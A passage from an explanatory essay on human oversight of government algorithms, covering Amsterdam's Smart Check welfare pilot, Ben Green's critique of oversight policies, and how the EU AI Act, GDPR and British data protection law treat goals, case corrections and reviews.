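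When the city stopped the project, the caseworkers went back to choosing the applications on their own, even though the city had found their decisions to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision. If the city demands proof that an algorithm doesn't discriminate but doesn't ask the same of its staff, it may end up with the more biased of the two.

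### Reviewing results afterwards

Careful preparation can't replace a later review. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. Amsterdam's tests on old records had suggested the bias was gone, and Allegheny County discovered its wrong scores only after call workers had used them in real cases.

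Reviewers often see outcomes for only some of the cases. If a city investigates only the applications that an algorithm flags, it never learns how many of the others contained errors. Similarly, the researchers who studied bail couldn't observe how defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released, and they needed data on 62 judges and a complicated estimate to get around this. A city could find out what the algorithm misses by investigating a small random sample of unflagged applications. But this would subject some honest people to an investigation, so somebody has to decide whether the knowledge justifies that.

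A review is also of little use if nobody can act on it. Amsterdam had an official who could stop the pilot. In the American lung allocation system, by contrast, the board changed the weights even though the committee that studied the evidence preferred to keep them.

### Does human oversight make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that governments rely far too much on people to correct algorithms. In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without any person, some required that staff be free to override the algorithm, and others required their involvement to be "meaningful". His argument has two parts:

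1. People mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is.
2. The policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Officials can answer any objection by saying that a person makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, they can blame that person instead of whoever chose the system.

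In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, despite doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, partly because judges would still have discretion. Amsterdam gave a similar assurance about Smart Check, which flagged applications for benefits. According to the tool's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide. Those checks might have prevented a wrongful refusal of benefits, but an innocent applicant who was flagged would still have faced scrutiny.

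Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. It could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved that justification. This would bring goal-setting into the open, because an agency can't justify an algorithm without saying what it is for. In an interview in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), Green adds that an algorithm can do well on accuracy and fairness and still fail because staff misunderstand its output or have no use for it. Tests of the algorithm alone would not reveal these problems.

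The evidence on bail supports the first part of Green's argument, but that on child protection is more favourable to oversight. Call workers in Allegheny County limited the damage from wrong scores, while a fully automated system would have acted on all of them. In Northampton County, supervisors who were free to ignore the score still used it to help children at high risk. Green's test would probably allow oversight in places like these, since there is some evidence that it works. His proposal is a stronger objection to assuming that oversight will work elsewhere.

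Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. An official who predicts poorly could still correct a mistaken record when hearing an appeal, or recognise that a rule was never meant for the case. An agency could offer appeals without asking staff to second-guess every prediction.

Institutional review can also fail. Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and Deloitte, and all three approved the project. Only the residents' council objected, and it had no veto. Green's requirement of democratic approval would have forced an earlier debate, but elected councillors might have approved the project too, especially after seeing the promising early tests. A vote would have given the goals more authority but would not have improved the predictions.

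### What the law requires

Most of the legal duties concern people who check individual cases. The rules deal less with who sets the goals, as the table shows for the European Union and Britain.

| Rule | Setting goals and weights | Correcting single cases | Reviewing results | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Forbids a few uses | No general duty | No general duty | In force |
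| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Developers must document them | Human oversight | Monitoring throughout use | Postponed to December 2027 for uses such as welfare |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Needs a specific and legitimate purpose | Limits on fully automated decisions | Some risk assessments need updating | In force |
| British data protection law | Needs a specific and legitimate purpose | Mostly a right to human intervention afterwards | Some risk assessments need updating | In force, with looser limits since February 2026 |

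#### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest general duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so a tool like Smart Check would probably qualify. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

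These duties demand more than putting a person at the end of the process. But they don't require overseers to reach any set level of accuracy, or anyone to show that their overrides improve decisions. A court could satisfy much of Article 14 by training its judges and giving them full authority, even if most of them did no better than chance.

The Act's documentation rules do cover goals. Annex IV requires developers to record what a system is "designed to optimise for", the main design choices and the reasons for them. The developer of the hospital's algorithm would have to write down that it predicts emergency readmission and explain why. Regulators can ask for the document, but the public has no general right to see it. Developers don't have to show that patients or voters agreed to the goal.

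Article 27 comes closer to Green's proposal. Before first using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess who could be harmed, how, and what they will do about it. They must send the results to a regulator but don't need anyone's approval. The Act also requires developers to monitor how their systems perform in use, which covers part of reviewing results.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. On that timetable, Amsterdam could run a system like Smart Check in December 2026 without meeting these duties.

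The bans have applied since February 2025. Among other things, they outlaw certain kinds of social scoring and using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. These are the Act's most direct limits on goals, because human oversight cannot make a banned use legal. They do not restrict the choice of weights in lawful uses.

#### Data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Organisations relying on consent or a contract must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

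An organisation can't avoid this rule merely by adding a person who approves everything. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice heard a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee who nearly always follows the score may therefore not count as the one deciding. But an employee who thinks hard about each case would satisfy Article 22, even if they predict worse than the score.

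The GDPR covers goals in less detail. An organisation must collect personal data for a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose, and must give people subject to fully automated decisions meaningful information about the logic involved. "Finding applications that need investigation" could be a legitimate purpose whether the organisation treats a false alarm as a tenth as bad as a miss or ten times as bad, even though that choice would determine how many innocent people a city investigates.

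Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since loosened the limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate most decisions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and offer human intervention to anyone who contests the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover a hospital that let an algorithm alone decide on a patient's care.

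The British approach relies on people to notice a bad decision and complain. This may work for an applicant who receives a letter refusing a loan, but it is less likely to help a patient who never hears that a nurse might have visited. A successful complaint about one case also doesn't oblige the organisation to reconsider the weights it uses in all the others.
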